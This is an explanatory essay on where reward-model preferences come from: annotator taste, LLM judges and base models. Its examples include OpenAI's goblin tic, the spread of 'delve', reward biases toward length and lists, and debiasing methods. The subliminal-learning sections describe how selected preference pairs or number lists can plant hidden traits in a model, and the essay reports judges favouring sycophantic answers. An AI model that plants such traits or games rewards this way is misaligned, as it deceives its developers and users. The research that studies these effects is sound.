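The instructions explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it and used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, while a reward unaffected by such words should do so in about half.

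The audit compared outputs for the same task, so the result can't come from goblins appearing more often in easy tasks. But outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the bonus.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of "goblin" rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. We would expect this if training added the same amount to the word's log-probability after every prompt, which would multiply its frequency by the same factor everywhere. A tripling would turn one mention per 100 Nerdy answers into three, and one per 10,000 other answers into three. The habit could therefore spread to all of ChatGPT and still show up mostly in Nerdy answers.

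At this step the taste spread through the policy, not the reward model. Someone who audited only the rewards for ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong, because the Nerdy reward didn't apply to them.

The habit probably spread further because OpenAI fine-tunes new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits a feedback loop through the data. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have reinforced the habit directly. OpenAI describes no training run that separates the two effects.

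The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

The case shows how far the effects of a narrow reward can spread, but it doesn't show that an annotator's taste was the cause. OpenAI doesn't say what produced the reward. It could have been a reward model trained on people's choices, an LLM judge with a written description of the personality, or something else.

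### Did annotators teach chatbots to "delve"?

The words "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release. A popular explanation is that companies hired annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where these words are supposedly more common, and that the annotators preferred answers containing them. If so, the annotators' habits of speech have spread into scientific writing around the world.

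Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for evidence of this. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and whose sudden rise in abstracts has no other obvious explanation. They searched the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties, and found none in which these words are especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, so a rare word would appear just a few times. An online experiment on whether people prefer abstracts with these words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve".

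The same researchers tried again in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. One was the base model, and the other, Llama Instruct, had also gone through Meta's later training, which includes DPO on preference data. "Underscore" as a verb appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in Llama Instruct's. Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the abstracts' human authors had.

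The second part tested whether people like such words. Llama Instruct wrote many abstracts from the same keywords, and the researchers selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract that had many of the overused words and one that had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. After excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or completed too few pairs, they had 4,039 choices from 213 people. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

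Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, but that score compares the estimate with 0, and no preference would be 0.5. The z-score implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5 and could easily be chance.

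Even if the preference is real, it seems too weak to explain the overuse. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. In the first section's idealized version of RLHF, with β at 5, that gap would make a policy that started with equal probabilities write the favored abstract 1.6 times as often as the other. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent, which would require a gap of 0.67, or a win rate of 66%, in the same calculation. The comparison is rough because each pair differed in many words at once and real training differs from the idealized version.

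"Nuanced" is even harder to explain, because its frequency rose more than any other word's, yet when the abstract with more overused words contained it, that abstract won only 46.6% of the time. By 2025, people may have learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, in which case annotators a few years earlier might have liked it more.

The experiment had no comparison group from other countries, so it can't show that the taste for these words is peculiar to the regions where companies hire. Juzek and Ward suggest that the annotators' youth may explain it instead, since most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots. They also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. They trained no reward model, so they didn't test whether one would learn this taste from the annotators' choices.

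The words may instead come from the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning, not from preference labels. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely, but there is some evidence for it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh also used 96 such prompts to compare successive stages of three openly documented training pipelines. Fine-tuning on example answers shifted the models furthest toward the answers most models give, and later stages changed little. This suggests that the preference comes from the people who wrote the examples rather than the annotators who chose between answers. But picking a single word is very different from writing an abstract, so preference labels may still matter more for "underscore".

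Preference training doesn't always produce verbal tics. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a Mandarin construction that commercial chatbots overuse. People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and the commercial models 2.4 to 8.7 times. Ten of twelve open models, including some trained with DPO, used it less than 0.5 times. Something in commercial training apparently causes the tic, but the open models are also small, which might explain the difference, and companies don't publish enough about their data to tell.

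*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that models overuse words for the same ideas, such as emphasis and importance, in several languages. A dialect of English can't directly explain the overuse in other languages. But this is weak evidence against annotators as the source, because a reward model that learned to reward talk of importance in English might well do the same in Korean.

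### Tastes hidden in unrelated data

In the examples so far, the favored feature is visible in the text. Language models can also pick up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models.

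Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal or person and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these continuations, which contained only numbers. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers that an ordinary copy had written. When asked to name a politician, the Qwen2.5 7B control student answered Trump about 0.06% of the time, while the student whose teacher was told it loved Trump did so about 78% of the time.

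The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. These students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts small added matrices. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to that method.

Those teachers wrote the training data, but a teacher can also pass on a quirk through labels alone. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with a visual preference gave numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student that started from the same model and trained on those labels acquired part of the preference. The student's wording also moved toward the teacher's. It was closer than a control student's wording on 168 examples and further away on 71.

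Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested preference pairs. An unbiased copy of Qwen2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, told that it loved cats, acted as the judge. The researchers scored each list by how much the love of cats changed its probability:

score = log-probability under the cat-loving judge − log-probability under a neutral judge.

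The highest-scoring list became the winner and the lowest-scoring list the loser. The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then asked both for their favorite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions. The first student gave cats a higher probability than the second did on 82% of the questions. The figure was 96% for lions but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

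Most LLM judges just write a verdict, and nobody subtracts a neutral judge's opinion from it. When Magistrali and colleagues had the animal-loving judge simply state which of two lists it preferred, the effect disappeared or reversed. The student trained on the judge's choices favored the animal more than the one trained on the reversed choices on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

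In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students to write lists of numbers or invented words. They rewarded each list by the probability that a judge that favored a particular animal gave it, without subtracting a neutral judge's probability. They compared students whose judges favored different animals, in 48 combinations of model, animals, type of list and way of giving the judge its preference. The student's preference shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of them. The shifts were small, with the largest changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18%, and they seldom affected which animal a student named.

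These hidden tastes were visible in the judges' scores. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Kim and Choi then gave students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much as before in other ways but no longer shifted toward one animal, which confirmed that such differences between the judges had caused the shift.

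### When judge and student are different models

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, plausibly because a connection between, say, the number 482 and owls is an accident of one model's weights that other models don't share. Kim and Choi's results support this. When they replaced the judge with a model from another family, they detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations they could test. Larger judges, including ones from the student's own family, also had no detectable effect. These judges still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favored different lists than the student's base model did.

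If the same condition holds for reward models, a Llama reward model trained on GPT-4's labels is largely safe from this kind of influence, while a Qwen reward model trained on a Qwen judge's labels may not be. This is a guess, because none of these studies trained a separate reward model.

The condition doesn't hold when someone deliberately selects the data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with an existing preference dataset and an instruction, such as to reply in Spanish. For each pair, they calculated how much the instruction raised the log-probability of the winning answer, subtracted the same quantity for the losing answer, and kept only the pairs with the largest differences. A model trained on those pairs replied in Spanish, even though no answer in the dataset was in Spanish.

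Their explanation is that almost any pair correlates slightly, positively or negatively, with almost any behavior. These correlations mostly cancel out in an ordinary dataset, but thousands in the same direction add up. The selected pairs also work on models with other architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms this with a small OLMo model that selected the pairs and four unrelated models that learned from them. Ordinary sentences presumably have more similar associations across models than lists of numbers do.

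An annotator with a hidden taste has much less influence than this selection does, because the taste would change only the close decisions and all the other pairs would stay in the dataset. The experiment therefore shows only what preference data can carry under the most favorable conditions.

Human annotators share no weights with any model, so they could pass on an unrelated opinion only through features that a model can find in the text. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* tested for this in PRISM. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs from each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations that participants had started without being told to discuss values or controversies. They used DPO to train a small Qwen model on each country's pairs, then gave each model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those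 of people in the four countries.

None of the four models matched its own country reliably better than the others. The Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries slightly worse, though within the margin of error. The American model used slightly more colons and the British model slightly more question marks, but a classifier could tell their answers apart with only 53% accuracy. With 600 pairs and a model of half a billion parameters, the study could have missed a weak effect, but it makes a strong one unlikely, at least for national opinions and data on this scale.

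## How much comes from the base model instead of the labels?

Models trained on the choices of PRISM's participants showed no detectable sign of the participants' national opinions, yet reward models do have leanings on subjects that no annotator labeled. These leanings may come from the base model, in which case what looks like an annotator's taste existed before the model was trained on any labels.

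Researchers can check how much comes from the base model by training reward models from different base models on the same labels. If these reward models differ more than repeated runs from the same base model do, the extra difference must come from the base models.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Most tests of reward models use answers that a researcher chose, so they miss leanings nobody thought to look for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with exhaustive token search. The method scores each token in the reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranks the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

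Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" only 0.11 below "freedom", which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53% to 47% for "freedom", but "freedom" wasn't among the Gemma-based model's top 20 tokens.

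The two models also scored different things lowest, mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model and mostly fragments of code for the Llama-based model. The 2025 paper suggests that these are traces of different training objectives, harmlessness for the Gemma-based model and helpfulness for the Llama-based one. The base model seems a likelier cause, since the preference data was the same. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because such words often appear in the rejected answers in that data.

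Across all ten reward models, whether two models shared a base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. When Christian and colleagues added the models' leaderboard positions to the regression, the coefficient for the base model was only 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position. A model's leaderboard position may depend on its base model, so the regression doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

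### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, measured the difference with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

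The team wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and recorded the median rank that each of the same ten reward models gave the words in each list. When the question asked for the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. They wouldn't have reversed if the models simply scored certain words higher regardless of the question, so the scores seem to reflect what the words mean.

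The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the group with the higher average would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The difference is also relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their top ten tokens. On average, the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 and 0.

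Results for a second set of lists, on moral values, were less consistent. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. Both differences appeared whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, so they look more like preferences for the words themselves than moral values.

Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion, and their developers used different data. The comparison alone therefore can't show that the base model is responsible.

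### The same difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues next compared how probable 82 nouns from the lists were as answers under two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For the best thing, Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The rankings reversed for the worst thing.

The difference appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, which the companies had already trained to follow instructions, and in the versions that had only been pretrained. Developers usually build reward models on instruction-tuned versions, which may already reflect the preferences of the company's own annotators. But those annotators can't be the only source of the difference, because it also appears in the pretrained versions.

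The team looked for the largest differences between Gemma and Llama by treating Llama as if RLHF had produced it from Gemma. In the idealized RLHF of the first section, training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(βr). If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is therefore log q − log p, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the prompt.

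Used directly, this formula gives huge values to tokens that neither model would ever write. If p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻⁸, the difference is 9.2, compared with 2.3 for a token that goes from 5% to 50%. The team therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

The rare token now scores almost zero and the common one 0.63. The researchers checked the score by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score correctly identified those words.

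For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" was the token that Llama 3.2 3B favored most relative to Gemma 2 2B. Among the tokens that Gemma favored relative to Llama, "Love" ranked second, behind a Markdown marker for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" on this comparison in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. Not every token fit this pattern, since "Friend" was also among those that Llama favored most. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, but this may partly reflect larger models putting more of their probability on a single answer.

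### Training on the same labels

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork's dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. Every 1,000 training steps, they repeated the exhaustive token search with the "greatest thing" question.

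With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first few thousand steps. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 pairs and before the end of the first of two passes through the data.

The labels pulled the two reward models toward each other, but each still showed the influence of its base model. "Choice" rose and "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama-based model's.

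The amount of data mattered more than its source. It took about 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but that number doesn't hold for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favored communion even more than Gemma's did. Its gap with Llama's didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

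The team also tested Generalizable Reward Models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. Their unusual training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve the base model's leanings. Representation anchoring, which penalizes drift from the pretrained model, could have the same side effect. The "LOVE" and "freedom" pair, the most striking example, comes from the Generalizable Reward Models project, so it may show more influence from the base model than is typical.

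In the controlled runs, the team measured the gap with only one question and seems to have trained only one reward model per condition. It also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the base model's leanings.

The small effect of changing the dataset is weak evidence that annotators have little influence, because Skywork's data and Unified Feedback each combine many annotation sources, so the experiment compared one mixture with another. A single LLM judge with a strong preference for, say, self-reliance might have had a much larger effect. Few pairs in either dataset probably bear on whether freedom is better than love, and one-word answers about values differ greatly from the explanations, code and advice that annotators mostly compare.

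### Where the labels have less to say

For some other biases, the labels seem to matter more than the base model. In JudgeBiasBench, for example, the two reward models that shared training data had more similar biases than the two that shared a base model.

I think the most likely reason is that the labels provide evidence about some features more often than others. Answers differ in length in almost every preference pair, so training keeps correcting the base model's preference about length. The base model's other preferences can survive when the labels provide little evidence about them.

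*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this, although it measured skill, not taste. The researchers trained 40 language models on the same human-labeled data, HelpSteer2, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The best base model improved the score by up to 14% over a Llama 3 model of similar size. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B instead of the pretrained version raised accuracy on safety from 64.7% to 84.6%, but on ordinary chat only from 93.9% to 95.3%.

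HelpSteer2 seems to contain little about safety, since the sample of its disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* had none on that subject. The reward model apparently got much of its sense of safety from Meta's earlier training, and so perhaps from annotators whom Meta had hired. (The chat scores were also near their ceiling, which left less room for a difference.)

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) varied both the base model and the labels. It used two datasets, one of about 270,000 pairs from the Tülu project, labeled by GPT-4o, and the other Skywork's mixture. Each cell below gives accuracy with the GPT-4o labels, then with Skywork's data. Guessing would give 25%.

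| Base model | Factual accuracy | Staying on topic | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (fine-tuned on example answers) | 74.3%, 62.9% | 71.3%, 93.7% | 62.3%, 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1%, 60.6% | 76.0%, 83.4% | 64.5%, 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4%, 62.5% | 76.2%, 92.3% | 63.9%, 66.7% |

Changing the dataset shifts the factual accuracy score by 9 to 13 points, while changing the base model shifts it by at most 6. On math, the base model matters at least as much as the dataset. Each figure is the best of several training runs, so small differences mean little.

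The advantage of the GPT-4o labels on factual accuracy may partly be an annotator effect. GPT-4o also helped decide which of the benchmark's answers were accurate, so a reward model that learned GPT-4o's standard would score higher. Malik and colleagues kept only the questions on which a Claude model agreed, which limits this effect but doesn't remove preferences that both models share.

### A leaning that resembles self-preference

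Malik and colleagues also found that reward models favor text from their own base model. They had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than the others did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tülu. All of them ranked the same answers, so a difference in quality can't explain the pattern. The pattern also held among reward models trained on the same dataset, although those trained on the Tülu data favored Tülu's answers more.

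This seriously complicates studies of inherited self-preference. If a Llama-based reward model trained on a Llama judge's labels favors Llama's writing, the preference may come from the labels or from the base model. The correlations with writing style that Fein and colleagues measured could also come from either source.

One possible mechanism is that a base model already represents how likely an answer is, and training on labels turns that representation into part of the reward because likely answers often win comparisons. This would explain why reward models favor their base model's answers, and why the 2025 token search found that common words tend to score higher. But that tendency weakened for the positive questions once Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were. Nobody has traced the mechanism inside a reward model.

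### Evidence from language models

The closest thing to a replication of the 2026 results is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, which tests policies instead of reward models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback, labeled by GPT-4, or HH-RLHF, labeled by crowd workers. They then gave the models situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star, with eight possible replies. From the models' choices, they estimated how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind.

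Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, regardless of which dataset it was trained on. The labels also mattered, since UltraFeedback moved both models toward informativeness and HH-RLHF moved both toward kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models didn't converge on the same weighting.

The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their annotators, and the researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, so even the effect of the data isn't due only to the labels. Half of the runs used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with the same ready-made reward model for both datasets. Only the DPO runs learned directly from the annotators' choices in each dataset.

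In an earlier experiment, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*) fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on their own and each other's instruction data, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Pretraining evidently mattered more, but neither grouping explains the biases well.

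Labels that address a subject directly can have much more influence. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions with answers typical of one demographic group or another, mixed in eleven proportions. All three came to favor the opinions of the group that was more common in the training data, usually by more than that group's share. They also shifted toward that group on survey questions left out of training, though less strongly.

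An existing preference was harder to remove with some training methods than with others. Liu and colleagues took versions of Llama that favored Democratic or Republican answers to different degrees and trained them on equal numbers of both kinds of answer. Further fine-tuning on example answers brought the models close to neutral, but DPO changed their preferences little.

That result shouldn't be applied to ordinary reward models, because DPO measures reward as a change from the starting model. When the labels are evenly split, DPO's loss is lowest if the relative probability of the two answers doesn't change, so the original preference remains. An ordinary reward model's loss is lowest when the two answers get equal scores, whichever one the base model favored. Enough evenly split labels should therefore remove the base model's preference on the questions they cover, but may not remove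 it on others.

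## What reduces the annotator's mark, and at what cost?

Whether an unwanted preference comes from the annotators or the base model, a developer can try to remove it by changing the training data, changing the reward model, or choosing different annotators. Each option requires someone to decide which preferences are unwanted, because no one can tell from the labels alone whether a preference that every annotator shares reflects taste or real quality. For example, Movva and colleagues had already decided that the voters' dislike of refusals was a fault when they reversed 1,000 LMArena labels.

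### Where reward models and people part ways

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of chatbot writing: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both had been through GPT-4o's editing and differed mainly in the feature.

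Four reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

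To see whether the labels could explain this, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of Skywork's training pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. They suggest that reward models amplify slight imbalances like these into strong preferences.

The percentages don't quite show amplification, because they reflect only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus for lists would score the list higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers, even though it had amplified nothing.

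Length is better evidence that reward models can rely on a feature more than people do, because overall the models favored the longer answer and the new raters favored the shorter one. But the labels may not be the cause, since length correlated with winning about as strongly in the training sample as in the new raters' choices. The models' preference for length may instead come from the base model, the rest of the training data, or another feature that tends to accompany length.

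### Training on counterfactual pairs

The researchers' remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. They took Skywork pairs where neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The original winner stayed the winner, so nobody had to label the new pair. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and for some features they mixed in a few ordinary pairs.

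The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often reward models chose the answer with more of it | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
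| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The largest improvement, for vagueness, was in agreement with three of the paper's own authors, who had designed the remedy. They served as the human judges because the questions required expertise in language processing.

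The method also only lowers the reward model's preference for a feature. The feature appears in the losing answer of every added pair, so the model learns to penalize it whether or not it overvalued it before. The model's preference for structure already matched people's, and its preference for sycophancy was already below theirs. Training lowered both, which probably explains why disagreement rose slightly.

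The reward models lost little general ability. Their average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, and fell by about 0.9% when the researchers trained against length, jargon and vagueness together. *RewardExplainer* (2026) mixes debiasing pairs with ordinary preference pairs in equal numbers to protect the reward model's general ability.

### Deleting the biased pairs

A seemingly simpler approach is to delete the pairs that contain the unwanted feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried this with bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*, and had to delete 57% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. The resulting reward model had almost no bias for or against either format, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.1% to 75.5% on the safety questions and from 71.4% to 64.4% on the harder chat questions.

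Deletion also has to be thorough, because a few biased pairs are enough to bring a preference back. In another experiment, a reward model trained on data with lists removed chose the version of an answer with a list 51% of the time. After the researchers added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. For bold text, the same proportion of biased pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

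A method that keeps the data worked better. The reward model learns two scores, one for quality and one for format, whose sum has to predict the labels. An extra loss term penalizes correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, and rewards that correlation for the format score. The format score is meant to capture the annotators' taste and is then discarded.

The first version of the penalty for bold text cut the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. Fewer than 2% of answers in typical preference data contain bold text, so many training batches had almost none, and the correlation was mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues then grouped the pairs with bold text together and skipped the penalty for batches without any. Accuracy recovered to 98.0%, and the reward model scored the bold version higher 54.5% of the time, down from 89%.

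This method attributes everything that goes with lists to format, including any real advantage that lists have in, say, a set of assembly instructions. This is an assumption, because the labels don't show which effects come from format alone.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model with a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned against several known biases, though not against formatting. The fine-tuned copy had a weaker preference for bold text, but it chose the version of a response with a list 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the original model.

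### Removing a direction from a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training, without changing its weights. Just before the last layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

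h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

Here p · h measures how far the answer's representation points in the direction of verbosity, and α sets how much of that to remove. When α is 1, none remains. The operation is called null-space projection. To remove several directions, the researchers make them perpendicular, then subtract each one.

If the last layer computes the score as w · h, the projection changes the score by

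−α (p · h)(w · p).

Suppose p · h is 2 for a verbose answer. If the last layer gives the direction a weight (w · p) of 0.3, the correction lowers the answer's score by 0.6. If the weight is −0.3, because the reward model penalizes verbosity, the correction raises the score by 0.6, so it works for a bias either for or against verbosity.

That is useful because several recent reward models have overcorrected for length and now penalize long answers, as the math problems in an earlier section showed. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at choosing the correct answer over an incorrect one, both when the correct answer is concise and when it is verbose.

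| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The Allen Institute's model preferred the wrong answer 44% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and the wrong one was shorter, compared with 19% when both were short. Projection reduced the 44% to about 25%. The DeBERTa model's score of 83.7% had come almost entirely from its preference for longer answers, and without that preference it performed at chance.

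Projection worked even better on the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After projection, the phrase changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. Results were mixed for position bias, a preference for options listed in a certain place. On math questions, projection cut the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork's Llama model stayed at about 7.6.

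Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections. It fell to 69.3% after correcting for length, for position, or with all the corrections together, and stayed at 70.1% after correcting for uncertainty. Fein and colleagues conclude that the corrections don't significantly harm the reward models, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points after the length correction.

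The correction also carried over to choosing the best of 64 answers, which is closer to how developers use reward models. On general prompts, the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. But this test used a new direction computed from similar prompts, not the one from math problems.

The same method didn't fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a single direction for "agrees with the user" doesn't encode whether the user is correct.

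The researchers judge that a reward model's preference for the writing of particular language models is also too entangled with content, and too dependent on the prompt, for a simple linear correction. This limits how much projection can reduce an annotator's influence. A preference for long answers is common to many annotation sources, but a reward model might learn a preference for one model's style from a single LLM judge.

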